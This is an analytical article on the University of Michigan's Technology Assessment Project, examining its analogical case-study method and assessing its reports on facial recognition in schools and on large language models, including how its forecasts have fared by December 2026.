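# The University of Michigan's Technology Assessment Project and Its Analogical Case-Study Method

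## The project, its roots in technology assessment, and its method

The Technology Assessment Project (TAP) is a research group at the University of Michigan that tries to anticipate how new technologies will affect society by studying how older ones did. Its field, technology assessment, examines a technology's likely effects on society early enough to inform policy. The field's best-known American institution was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress until Congress defunded it in 1995. No single body has replaced it. Before TAP existed, Sadowski and Guston's article *Technology Assessment in the USA* found the work scattered among government agencies, advocacy groups and university centers, with too little contact between them to be called a network. TAP is now one of the university centers doing this work.

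TAP has published four reports. *Cameras in the Classroom*, by Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), covers facial recognition in schools, and *In Communities We Trust* (2021) covers vaccine hesitancy. *What's in the Chatterbox?*, by Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues (2022), covers large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce and process language. *The Reactor Around the Corner* (2025) covers small nuclear reactors.

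The project began in 2019, according to *Technology assessment Project*, a page on the website of the project's director, Shobita Parthasarathy. She is a professor of public policy who has written books on genetic testing and on patents, and she also directs the project's parent, the Science, Technology, and Public Policy program (STPP). The Ford School's *A program like no other* (2022) says that in 2005 a university task force recommended hiring a senior and a junior professor to start STPP. The university hired only the junior one, Parthasarathy, who ran STPP from 2006 to 2011 and took it over again in 2016.

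Students do much of TAP's work. Parthasarathy and Molly Kleinman, STPP's managing director, co-wrote both AI reports, but their co-authors in 2020 were a recent graduate and a master's student. The 2022 team also included a postdoctoral researcher in human-computer interaction, a master's student in environmental justice and two undergraduates, one in computer science and one in political science. TAP's funding comes project by project. In 2021 STPP received $400,000 from the Ford Foundation and $165,000 from the Sloan Foundation, and at least the Sloan grant was for research on LLMs. Sloan and the university's Graham Sustainability Institute paid for the reactor study.

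### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, Congress got much of its technical advice from the executive agencies whose proposals it had to judge. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The Technology Assessment Act of that year created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

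An agency study could begin in only three ways. The chair of a congressional committee could request one, including on behalf of the committee's majority or its senior minority member. The Technology Assessment Board, a panel of six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties, could also request one. Finally, the OTA's director could start one after consulting the board.

*Policy analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal staff review, describes how the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) conducted its studies. The in-house staff was small, about 130 people at the end of 1992, so each study relied on an advisory panel, workshops and outside contractors who represented a range of interests. Drafts then went through several rounds of outside review. A finished report typically contained an analysis of the problem and a set of options for Congress. By design, the OTA did not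 recommend one option over another. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, favored such an arrangement because, he said, many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do and prefer a trustworthy account of their choices, with the pros and cons of each.

The OTA produced about 750 publications in two decades, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Critics complained that the full reports were slow (some took 18 months or more), that the agency leaned toward the Democrats, and above all that it duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service and of Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The duplication argument prevailed in 1995, when Congress was cutting the size of government. Critics writing for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, later argued that the OTA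 had treated ethical and social effects unevenly, had drawn too little on the views of lay people, and had misleadingly implied that policy analysis can be free of value judgments. Former OTA staff dispute at least the point about lay people; one called it "outrageous".

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so bringing the OTA back would take little more than money and new appointments to its boards, but Congress has not provided the money. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out. A 2023 bill to rename and update the agency had eleven sponsors, all Democrats, and did not get past a House committee (LegiScan, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, 2023). In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025).

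The newest attempt, dated October 29, 2026, would rebuild the agency as the Congressional Office of Technology. Its five lead sponsors include a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. Several of its terms seem to address the complaints of 1995. The office would have to reply to questions within two weeks and coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the office would also keep the capacity for longer assessments. But the bill doesn't specify an amount of funding, and Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, noted that its sponsors had about two months left on the congressional calendar to pass it.

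Congress might also get technology assessments without a separate agency to produce them. The GAO published 16 between 2002 and 2019 and opened a dedicated office for them in 2019. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a federal advisory body, released two draft bills. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make that GAO office permanent, and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would give Congress its own science and technology advisor.

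### How TAP differs from the OTA

TAP shares two words of its name with the OTA, and it shares the aim of informing policy before a technology settles in. Neither its website nor the method chapters of its 2020 and 2022 reports mention the agency, so the link is one of name and purpose. (There is an indirect connection through a 2002 paper that TAP does cite, whose authors saw the OTA's closure as a chance to reinvent the field outside Congress.)

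TAP works very differently from the OTA, which had a client with the power to set its agenda. TAP has no client, so it chooses its own topics, and it invites anyone to email suggestions. Its readership is also mixed as a result. The facial recognition report ends with lists of questions for parents to ask schools and for schools to ask vendors, and the LLM report includes a code of conduct for developers. Having no client lets TAP study subjects that no committee chair has asked about, but it also means that nobody in government has promised to read the results, a weakness that Sadowski and Guston see in university centers generally.

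An OTA study involved professional staff, contractors, an advisory panel and many outside reviewers. TAP's two AI reports were each the work of four to seven people, some of them undergraduates. The OTA had no standard method, and its 1993 review found that methods varied considerably from one report to the next. TAP uses the same method every time, which makes its reports easier to compare but exposes them all to the same errors.

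TAP comes close to what the OTA's critics wanted on equity, since it has considered in its reports from the start which groups a technology will harm. It does not come close on lay participation. Both method chapters describe a team reading scholarly literature and primary sources, with no step at which students, parents or residents speak for themselves. TAP also makes recommendations that the OTA could not have published, such as the 2020 report's call for a ban on facial recognition in schools.

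### Two findings from science and technology studies

Galligan and colleagues argue that innovations "are more predictable than we think", whereas policymakers often say they cannot regulate a new technology well because it moves too fast and its consequences are unpredictable. The argument rests on two lessons from science and technology studies (STS), a field that examines the historical, social and political sides of science and technology.

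One premise is that technologies reflect the societies that make them. Health care in the United States, for example, is private and competitive. Parthasarathy's earlier research found that American biomedical innovation therefore tends to favor technical novelty and sophistication, sometimes at the expense of usefulness in diagnosis or treatment. If the premise is right, an analyst who knows the health care market can anticipate some features of a new genetic test before anyone builds it.

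Past controversies also show who is likely to be harmed, who is likely to resist and on what grounds, and which remedies might work. For example, people in Western countries have long tried to limit government surveillance, and nearly the same concern has come up over unrelated technologies. When scientists began storing biological samples, scholars and interest groups feared that the police might get access to them. The concern came up again when US officials sought the social media passwords of visa applicants.

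TAP draws on a wide range of comparisons because STS scholars treat a technology as a sociotechnical system, meaning devices together with the people, rules and institutions that make them work. Under that definition, a police officer stationed in a school counts as a surveillance technology, and TAP's analogues (the earlier cases whose histories it uses) include practices, institutions and a court ruling.

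### Real-time technology assessment

The idea of studying analogues systematically is older than TAP. Both AI reports quote Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, who proposed to attach social research to scientific research from the outset instead of waiting for finished products. Their test case was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the atomic scale, which then had large federal funding and few applications. The proposal had four components to be run together:

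- **Analogical case studies** of earlier innovations, to see who responded to them, how, and through which channels.
- **Research program mapping**, which tracks who is working on what in the laboratories.
- **Communication and early warning**, which follows media coverage and public attitudes through surveys and content analysis.
- **Technology assessment and choice**, in which researchers and members of the public work through scenarios together and the researchers may change course as a result.

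The paper suggests two analogues for artificial cells, an imagined product of nanotechnology. One is the history of medical implants, from prosthetics to organ transplants. The other is the mixing of natural and artificial things, for which genetically modified organisms are the recent precedent.

TAP built its whole method on the first component. It presents scenario exercises, work inside laboratories and public deliberation as related approaches, but its own procedure does not include them. In the 2002 design, surveys and laboratory visits would have shown whether the new technology was following the path that the old cases suggested, and the analysts could then have corrected themselves. TAP publishes each report once, so any correction has to come from later events.

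TAP differs more deeply from Guston and Sarewitz on prediction. Guston and Sarewitz call it a "central truth" that the spread of technology through society is largely unpredictable. They think good decisions are still possible, just as building codes and land-use plans reduce hurricane damage even though nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far in advance. In their view, the cases help people notice problems and adjust in small steps. TAP opens with the claim that innovations are more predictable than policymakers suppose, which requires the cases to support prediction as well.

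### The procedure

TAP called its method "analogical case comparison" in 2020 and now calls it "analogical case study" (ACS). Okerlund and colleagues describe the method more fully, and their account combined with the 2020 version gives eight steps.

1. **Train a mixed team.** For the LLM report, faculty, staff and students began in May 2021 with basic concepts from the history and sociology of technology. They also read speculative fiction about AI to loosen their imaginations.
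2. **Review the literature on the new technology.** The team learns how it works, who builds it and pays for it, and what effects people already expect. In 2021 the writing on LLMs was thin, and almost all of it came from language-processing researchers and journalists.
3. **List analogues of two types.** A Type 1 case does something similar to the new technology, as closed-circuit television does to facial recognition. A Type 2 case had effects like those that people already expect of the new technology. Biobanks, which store biological samples for research, entered the 2020 study because they had raised disputes over consent and over who owns data about the body.
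4. **Study the history of each analogue:** how people developed it, used it, regulated it and fought over it.
5. **Pool the findings.** Members present their cases to one another and ask what each implies for the new technology.
6. **Add cases and repeat** until no new implications appear. The breathalyzer joined the 2020 study in this way, because of the disputes over its accuracy.
7. **Group the results into a few broad implications,** TAP's word for the social effects it forecasts. Eleven analogues yielded five implications in 2020, and "dozens of cases" yielded six in 2022.
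8. **Write recommendations,** drawing where possible on remedies that worked in the earlier cases.

The sixth step depends on judgment. The 2022 team stopped when its members "were confident" that they had exhausted the implications they could anticipate. A team with different training might have stopped earlier or later, or identified different implications, which is presumably why the first step calls for a mixed group.

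Equity influences which topics TAP chooses, which cases it studies, and how it reads them. TAP chose schools for its first report partly because facial recognition there would affect especially vulnerable people. The LLM team studied two medical devices, the spirometer and the pulse oximeter, to learn what happens when bias is built into an instrument. In reading each history, the team also asks who was harmed. In 2020, asking this led the researchers to treat metal detectors as an issue of race rather than school safety, and to reexamine measures whose stated purpose was protection. An analyst who recorded only whether metal detectors reduced the number of weapons would have missed this. The drawback is that a search organized around harm will find harms more reliably than benefits, although the 2022 report does find some benefits, such as more privacy for disabled people who now depend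 on human assistants.

### The inference, and whether patterns recur

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning behind a typical TAP forecast runs like this:

- **Premise 1.** Social patterns in how people develop, adopt and contest technologies recur from one technology to another.
- **Premise 2.** The new technology resembles an earlier one in some feature.
- **Premise 3.** In the earlier case, that feature helped to bring about a certain effect.
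- **Conclusion.** Unless designers or policymakers do something about it, the new technology will probably have a similar effect.

If the premises are true, the conclusion is more likely but not guaranteed. The third premise is easy to overlook. For example, British schools installed closed-circuit television for security but came to use it mostly to monitor students' behavior. That history is much more relevant to facial recognition if the change happened because an installed camera network is easy to put to new uses than if it came from something peculiar to British school discipline.

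Type 1 cases fit this scheme directly, but Type 2 cases fit it less well because the team picked them for having the effect in question. A biased medical device can't be evidence that LLMs will be biased, because the team chose the device expecting that they would be. Such a case can show how the bias escapes notice, who is harmed by it, and what people have tried to do about it.

The first premise matters most, and Guston and Sarewitz warn about it in the paper that TAP builds on. They write that one "cannot make simple extrapolations" from past cases, since each has its own context and contingent circumstances. In their example, the public responded differently to genetic modification in medicine and in agriculture. A forecaster who treated genetic modification as a single precedent for nanotechnology could not have known from the technique alone which response to expect. Guston and Sarewitz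 also recognize that the value of the exercise depends on the ability to identify the right analogues.

STS scholars have a good but limited reply. The patterns depend more on societies than on devices. Companies still seek markets, police forces still seek information, and poor neighborhoods still have less say over what gets built in them, so it would be surprising if people received each new technology in an entirely new way. TAP also deliberately draws its cases from many sectors. If the same thing happened with airport searches, school police and street stops, it is harder to explain by circumstances particular to any one of them.

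But this reply makes the forecast depend on context, which puts TAP's two lessons in tension. If technologies reflect the societies that make them, a case from a different society is weaker evidence. The 2020 report uses school cameras in Britain and India's national biometric identity system to forecast what will happen in American schools. Those inferences may well be sound, but they need an argument that the relevant conditions also hold in the United States, and the general claim that patterns recur is not enough to show that.

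Guston and Sarewitz suggest a more modest use of past cases, which is to frame hypotheses and identify what deserves watching. The objection does not apply to that use. TAP's 2022 report uses the same language in its method chapter ("We hypothesize that by understanding how societies have managed past technologies"), but its summary concludes that LLMs "will produce enormous social change" and lists six kinds. The list gives no dates or probabilities, so anyone checking it against events must first decide what would count as a failed prediction.

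## Facial recognition in schools: the 2020 report

Facial recognition software takes measurements from an image of a face, such as the distance between the eyes, and searches a database for similar measurements. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one record, while a school camera that checks everyone at the door compares each face with many.

When TAP began its work in 2019, a few American school districts had started using facial recognition cameras, mostly to spot intruders. Galligan and colleagues chose schools because the practice had not yet spread and because it would affect children, who must attend school and so can't easily avoid the cameras. At a webinar in September 2020, they were asked whether their conclusions applied outside schools. Parthasarathy replied that because children are vulnerable, using the technology in schools requires a very strong justification.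 The argument for a ban in schools therefore doesn't automatically apply to airports.

### Eleven analogues and five implications

Six of the report's eleven analogues are ways of watching or searching people: stop-and-frisk policing, airport security, predictive policing (using software to forecast crime) and, in schools, closed-circuit television (CCTV), metal detectors and police officers. Two more identify people by their bodies: fingerprinting and Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which records fingerprints, irises and faces. The remaining three are the breathalyzer, biobanks and *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1990 ruling that a leukemia patient did not own the cells from which his doctor had developed a patented cell line.

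School police officers are on the list because they watch students, judge who looks suspicious and can start a process that ends in punishment. Facial recognition still leaves most of this work to people, who decide where the cameras go, confirm each match and define misbehavior. Galligan and colleagues expect bias to enter through these decisions, as it did with the officers. Black students were more than twice as likely as their white classmates to face detention or arrest at school. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because an officer chooses whom to watch while a camera scans every face that passes. Any bias at that stage would have to come from the placement of the cameras or from uneven error rates.

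The team drew five implications from the cases:

| Implication | Main analogues | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worse racism | Stop and frisk, airport security, school police, metal detectors | In the late 1990s, Black and Latino people were about 49% of New York City's population and 84% of those whom police stopped. |
| Surveillance becomes normal | School CCTV, fingerprinting, Aadhaar | Schools took fingerprints in the 1980s to help find kidnapped children; schools now use them for lunch payments. |
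| A narrower idea of the "acceptable" student | School CCTV, predictive policing, Aadhaar | British students said that wearing a hoodie attracted suspicion from camera operators. |
| A trade in student data | Biobanks, *Moore*, predictive policing | Courts told patients that they had no property rights in their tissue. |
| Lasting inaccuracy | Breathalyzers, CCTV, fingerprinting, predictive policing | Judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey barred more than 30,000 breath tests in a year because of badly maintained machines. |

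The report is inconsistent about *Moore*. Its list of analogues says the court decided that consent and notification "can be overlooked in the name of innovation", but its longer account says the doctor had a duty to tell Moore about the research and the profit it might bring. On the longer account, the case is a poor precedent for secretly taking students' data, although it would still make it hard for students to claim ownership of that data.

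The best evidence for a trade in student data comes from Vigilant Solutions, which is not among the eleven analogues. The company sold license-plate cameras to private clients, pooled the data and sold police access to it. The database became so valuable that Vigilant began giving the cameras away. It also sold facial recognition to schools, so its example is close to direct evidence about the industry.

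### School cameras in Britain

The British case is the report's main support for "mission creep", the spread of a surveillance system to uses beyond its original purpose. About 85% of secondary schools in the United Kingdom had CCTV, installed to identify suspects and deter crime. It did neither very well, according to the research that Galligan and colleagues cite. Staff did not watch the screens constantly, and some offenders moved out of view. Administrators also used the footage to catch students smoking, bullying or skipping class. In interviews, students said the cameras made them feel distrusted and powerless, and that operators judged them by their clothes.

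The report argues that administrators can easily put an installed camera network to a new use because it records everything. Facial recognition would make this even easier because the software also identifies students by name. The team therefore expects that schools that buy the software to stop intruders will end up using it on their own students.

This is one of the report's better inferences, because it identifies a cause that plausibly carries over to facial recognition. But the evidence is weaker than the report's summary suggests. The summary says that British schools used the cameras "most often" to monitor behavior, while the full chapter shows only that they often did so and gives no count. Interviews are better evidence of how students felt about the cameras than of how often staff used them for each purpose. Catching bullies is also arguably part of keeping a school safe.

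The choice of Britain for this case is also odd, because by the team's own figures, 81% of American public schools had security cameras in 2015–16. A history of those cameras would have avoided the question of whether British experience applies in the United States.

The analogy might also understate the risk to privacy. Kleinman, who co-wrote the report, pointed out in Route Fifty's *The hazards of facial recognition in schools* (2023) that CCTV footage usually stays on a server at or near the school. Facial recognition data goes to a company, which often keeps it indefinitely.

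### Aadhaar and damaged fingerprints

Indians need an Aadhaar number for welfare, pensions, mobile phones and much else, and must supply biometric data to get one. Some can't, because manual laborers often have worn fingerprints and leprosy can damage both fingers and eyes. In the state of Jharkhand, 20% of households failed to get their food rations, more than five times the failure rate under the previous system. Trouble with the scanner was especially common among the people most likely to need rations.

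Galligan and colleagues reason that any biometric system controlling access to a service will exclude the people whose bodies it reads badly. Facial recognition made more errors with people of color, women, children, and disabled and gender-nonconforming people. If schools used it for lunch payments, library loans and attendance, students in these groups would be the ones who went without lunch or were wrongly marked absent.

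The mechanism is convincing, but the Jharkhand figure is a poor guide to the size of its effect. The team does not say how many of the failures came from damaged fingerprints. A cafeteria worker who knows a child can also let the child through, while a ration shop may not be able to do the same for its customers.

The inference also depends on the kind of system a school buys. If a camera unlocks a door only for faces it recognizes, a missed match shuts a student out. The system in Lockport, New York, instead compared faces from 300 cameras with a list of people barred from school property, according to *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (Foss, 2023). With such a list, a missed match has no consequence for an ordinary student, and the danger is a false match with someone on the list.

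A problem like Aadhaar's has already occurred in admissions testing. Kleinman told Route Fifty that an anti-cheating tool failed to match a research assistant's face to her identification when she took a test for graduate school. The assistant, a young woman of color, had great difficulty getting her results. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the team's prediction that an automated system controlling access would make errors and leave people with no easy way around them.

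### The recommendations

Galligan and colleagues recommend banning facial recognition in schools. If it isn't banned, they recommend a national moratorium, which they expect to last five years, while an advisory committee studies the technology and the government puts regulations in place. A federal agency would decide what error rates make a system unusable.

*Cameras in the Classroom* advises schools that go ahead anyway to buy the technology only if no alternative would do the job, and never to use it to police student behavior. It also recommends that each school delete student data at least once a year, run a pilot with success criteria set in advance, and employ a trained person to maintain the system.

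Several of these rules follow from the analogues. The rule about behavior addresses a problem seen with the British cameras, and the rule about staff addresses one seen with the breathalyzer, for which Canadian forensic scientists recommend at least 54 hours of training and examination per officer. The response to Aadhaar is weaker. The team asks for appeals procedures, but none of its fifteen recommendations requires the obvious remedy, which is for schools to keep a manual way of buying lunch or checking in.

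### The choice of cases

A ban on every use in schools needs evidence about benefits as well as harms. In the webinar, Kleinman said that Galligan and colleagues could not find a use whose potential benefits outweighed its potential harms. But the team had looked mainly at things that went wrong. The team records some claimed benefits, such as fingerprint payment shortening lunch lines and reducing stigma for children on free meals, but presents none of the eleven analogues as a success.

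The report could have included cases that turned out better. By its own figures, 94% of American public schools locked or monitored their doors, which serves much the same purpose as a camera that looks for intruders. Apple's phones recognize their owners' faces but keep the data on the phone. Apple's practice appears in the report's chapter on policy, but using it as an analogue would have raised the useful question of how much of the expected harm comes from recognizing faces and how much from sending the data to a company, which can't be answered using only cases that went badly.

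The forecast about student data is also partly circular, because the team picked the Type 2 cases for their effects. Parthasarathy explained in the webinar that the team suspected facial recognition would create markets in data, so it looked at existing markets in human tissue and genetic information. The report then cites those markets among its reasons for expecting a market in student data. Apart from Vigilant, it offers little independent support for the forecast.

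Galligan and colleagues did not plan their findings on breathalyzers or on the racial effects of school police and metal detectors, which emerged during the research. Much of the debate over facial recognition's accuracy concerned biased algorithms, but the breathalyzer showed that even a device measuring a simple chemical quantity gives bad results when police neglect it. Some breathalyzer manufacturers had also refused to let outsiders examine their software, claiming trade secrecy.

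So the method can reveal unexpected kinds of harm, which counts against the charge that the team found only what it already expected. This does not answer the complaint about one-sidedness, because the breathalyzer is another technology that went wrong.

### Can the technology be accurate enough?

The report says it is "almost impossible to achieve complete accuracy" with facial recognition, which is true of nearly any measuring device. A one-page summary from the University of Michigan (2021) makes the much stronger claim that it is "impossible to achieve high levels of accuracy".

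The report's own figures don't support the stronger claim. Its main source is a December 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these systems, which covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. That is a serious disparity, but it is a ratio, and a hundred times a very small error rate may still be small. For white men, Galligan and colleagues give an error rate of at most 0.8%, which most people would call accurate. (They partly rely there on a study of software that guesses a person's gender, a different task from matching a face to a name.)

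Those NIST results are now seven years old and are weak evidence about products on sale in 2026. In 2023 Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group whose members sell security equipment, told Foss that demographic gaps in accuracy were "mostly a solved problem". Foss's article gives no test results to support the claim. Newer NIST scores could show whether the best algorithms still have those gaps, but not how well a school's system works, since that also depends on its cameras, photographs and staff. Children are particularly difficult to recognize because their faces change quickly, and the team warns that reference pictures more than a year old will work badly.

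Even a system with a very low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose a system checks 1,000 people a day against a list of barred visitors and wrongly flags one in a thousand. It will raise one false alarm a day, or about 180 in a school year, while most schools will have few real intruders. Staff can raise the threshold for a match, but then they will miss more of the people they are looking for.

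Having a person check the matches helps to some extent. Police in South Wales said they had made over 450 arrests using facial recognition and had arrested none of the more than 2,000 people the software wrongly flagged. But Galligan and colleagues note that the police control which statistics they release, and that a false match can lead to contact with the police even without an arrest.

Against the promise of better software, the team also argues that perfect accuracy could make things worse. A flawless system would follow every student all day, making minor rule-breaking easier to punish and the data more valuable to sell. This argument holds for the forecasts about surveillance, conformity and data markets, which don't depend on software errors. But the students whom Aadhaar-style errors would shut out would plainly be better off with accurate software. The case for a ban could therefore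 survive much better accuracy, but it would rest much more heavily on the analogies to the British cameras and Vigilant.

### New York's study and ban

Lockport's $1.4 million system went live in January 2020. State officials had required, among other conditions, that the district enter no students in its database of potential threats, and Time reported that the district stopped using the system later that year. Parents had gone to court, and the New York Civil Liberties Union had sued the state's education department for approving the system. By July 22, 2020, both houses of the legislature had passed a moratorium. TAP's report mentions that vote, so the report can't have caused it.

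The resulting law, as given in the New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, barred schools from nearly all biometric identification until July 2022 or until the education commissioner authorized it, whichever came later. The commissioner could not authorize it until the state's Office of Information Technology Services had studied the matter. Compliance during the moratorium is disputed. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) said it had evidence that officials were approving grants for schools to buy the technology.

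The study came out in August 2023. Route Fifty reported that the office doubted facial recognition would prevent shootings, because the system would flag only people who did not belong in the building, and 70% of school shooters from 1980 to 2019 were current students. The office wrote that the technology "may only offer the appearance of safer schools". Galligan and colleagues had similarly warned of "security theater".

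TAP's parent program claims the 2020 report had some influence on state policy. According to the University of Michigan's *Facial Recognition in Schools*, the state's study cited the report and its finding, drawn from British CCTV, that facial recognition would normalize constant surveillance. The same page says the state legislature then banned the technology in schools.

Betty Rosa, New York's education commissioner, signed the order banning facial recognition in the state's schools (New York State Education Department, 2023), using power that the 2020 law had given her. The ban lasts "unless and until" a commissioner issues a new order, so a successor could lift it without a vote in the legislature. In January 2024 a member of the Assembly introduced a bill to ban biometric identification in schools by statute, and it was referred to the Assembly's education committee (New York State Senate,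 2024).

Rosa's reasons overlap only partly with TAP's. She cited higher rates of false matches for some groups, the lack of parental consent, and the limited evidence that the technology had prevented violence. She found that these concerns outweighed the claimed benefits "at this time", which suggests that better evidence could change the decision. She also let schools decide for themselves about other biometrics and described the concerns about fingerprinting as minimal, whereas TAP had used school fingerprinting as a warning. The report may well have strengthened the case against facial recognition in Albany, but the parents and the civil liberties lawyers had started the process, and the commissioner did not accept everything that TAP's analogies implied.

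### Facial recognition in schools today

Schools elsewhere have continued to buy facial recognition. Some in Michigan, TAP's home state, now use it to identify and verify visitors. Kleinman discussed this in an April 2026 interview with Michigan Public, a radio network. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Kleinman shares expertise and concerns regarding facial recognition in schools* (2026), she called the technology "a simple technical fix" for a complicated social problem and urged schools to spend the money on staff and support for students. School shootings put administrators under pressure to act. By October 2023, Education Week (2023) had counted 33 shootings with injuries or deaths that year, and 177 since 2018.

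Screening visitors is the most defensible use of facial recognition in schools. New York's study allowed that safety concerns might justify it, and Parker told Foss that it was what schools wanted. But if the team is right about the British cameras, mission creep would begin with this use. Whether the Michigan schools go on to scan their own students will be a fair test of that forecast.

Very little is known about the effects of facial recognition in schools. Lockport used its system for less than a year. In 2023, Rosa found little information about real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence. The pilot that Galligan and colleagues recommended would supply some of the missing evidence, since a school would have to count its false matches, check whether crime had merely moved off campus, and ask how the cameras affected students and their families.

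## Large language models: the 2022 report and what has happened since

The TAP team began studying LLMs in May 2021 and published *What's in the Chatterbox?* in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best-known model at the time was GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user gave it. Few people outside the technology industry had used LLMs, and no country had a law specifically about them.

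Three of the report's six implications concern building the models. Okerlund and colleagues expected data centers to harm communities with little political power. They expected developers to want ever more text and to exploit marginalized groups to get it, much as a Google contractor had exploited homeless Black people in Atlanta to collect face scans. They also expected companies to make LLMs seem normal by promoting them as empowering and blaming users for the models' failures. Boeing, for example, blamed the pilots after the first 737 MAX crash, and governments grounded the planes only after a second.

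The other three forecasts concern how LLMs are used. LLMs would reinforce inequality, mainly by repeating the biases of old texts. They would change skilled work, leaving people with the harder and more stressful cases. They would also fragment society, as people got information tailored to their own views. The last forecast also has a hopeful side, because the team thought LLMs would help other outsiders do what AIDS activists did in the 1980s, when they taught themselves immunology and changed how scientists tested drugs.

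Another chapter applies the method to scientific research. One of its analogues is an 1836 law that required the US Patent Office to hire technically trained examiners. The examiners found few applications worth granting, and patent agents protested until the office lowered its standards. The team inferred that scientists would similarly resist having LLMs judge their work.

### Highways and data centers

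In the mid-twentieth century, American city planners used federal highway money to clear neighborhoods they considered blighted, many of them Black or immigrant. The program displaced about 32,400 families a year in the early 1960s. (The report's summary describes all of these families as Black and immigrant, but its full chapter does not.) Okerlund and colleagues reasoned that technology companies looking for cheap land would displace poor residents too.

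Both cases involve cheap land, but highway planners could force people to sell their homes, while a data center developer usually has to find a willing seller. Developers can also choose among many sites, and cheap rural land has few homes on it. Rising rents could still push people out, as they did during a fracking boom that the team cites, but fracking brought in a large workforce and a finished data center employs few people.

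The chapter is stronger on water, power and pollution, because the team could look at real data centers. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft and Yahoo together used 41.8 million watts, while all the homes and small businesses there used 9.5 million. A medium-sized center needed 360,000 gallons of water a day. That is under 3% of Ann Arbor's use, but it could seriously burden a small town in a drought.

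### The spirometer and medical advice

A spirometer measures how much air a patient breathes in and out, and its software judges whether the result is normal. The software used a lower standard for Black patients, a practice that goes back to slaveholders' claims of Black inferiority. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify for some treatments. In 1999 an insulation manufacturer used the same reasoning to make it harder for Black employees to claim compensation for asbestos disease.

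The team expected an LLM that summarized medical research to repeat such assumptions, and expected doctors to trust the answer because it looked objective. LLMs have since repeated such assumptions. When Omiye and colleagues asked four models about lung capacity, kidney function and similar topics, all four sometimes gave discredited race-based answers (*Large Language Models Propagate Race-Based Medicine*, 2023).

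Newer evidence suggests that the spirometer analogy correctly predicted bias but was a poor guide to its direction. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. But they also recommended urgent care and invasive procedures more often for patients labeled Black or homeless, whereas the spirometer led to too little care.

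The spirometer has also proved easier to fix than the team thought. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended replacing race-specific tables of reference values with a single standard for all races. An LLM has no equivalent table to replace, so finding its biases takes repeated testing.

### Turnitin and machine-written text

Turnitin compares students' essays with a database of earlier papers and other sources. Its spread created a market for ways to evade it, and Okerlund and colleagues correctly predicted the same contest between detection and evasion over machine-written text. Turnitin released a detector for AI writing in April 2023, other companies sold tools to disguise such writing, and in 2025 Turnitin began trying to detect the disguised text.

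The analogy missed an important difference, which is that a plagiarism checker can show a teacher the copied passage, while an AI detector gives only an estimate and leaves an accused student with no source to dispute. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023) that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. The report predicted widespread suspicion but did not discuss false accusations.

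### The recommendations

The report makes twelve policy recommendations. The most ambitious is for a federal agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to evaluate and approve LLMs, and to regulate the apps built on them more strictly where the stakes are higher. The team also recommends a national privacy law, yearly public testing, rules on copyright, and environmental reviews of data centers that consider local utility prices. To deal with lost jobs, it recommends retraining, a guaranteed basic income and universal health care.

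A separate code of conduct asks developers to:

- let authors keep their work out of training data, and open that data to inspection;
- label machine-written text and give users a way to complain;
- maintain existing models instead of only building new ones;
- design models for specific purposes.

The industry did the opposite on the last point and made general-purpose models its main product. The European Union has come closer to what the team wanted on training data. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data they trained on.

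The report's chapter on privacy describes how geneticists learned to seek consent from whole communities, since one person's DNA reveals information about relatives. Community consent is the report's most original idea about data, but the recommendations include only an individual right to opt out.

### How the forecasts have fared

These verdicts are as of December 2026. "Wrong" means that events so far contradict the forecast, since almost none has a deadline.

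| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Data centers will strain local resources and raise utility bills | Largely borne out |
| Governments will treat data centers as critical infrastructure and protest against them as a crime | Partly borne out |
| Local objections will have little effect on where companies build | Wrong overall |
| Translation beyond English and Chinese will be poor | Wrong for major languages |
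| LLMs will transform more jobs than they eliminate | Undecided |
| LLMs will end human content moderation | Wrong so far |
| Workers will resist | Borne out |
| Academic publishers will build their own LLMs | Partly borne out |
| LLMs will fail to recognize novel research | Undecided |
| Scientists will come to distrust LLMs | Partly borne out |
| Only a few large firms will develop LLMs | Partly borne out |

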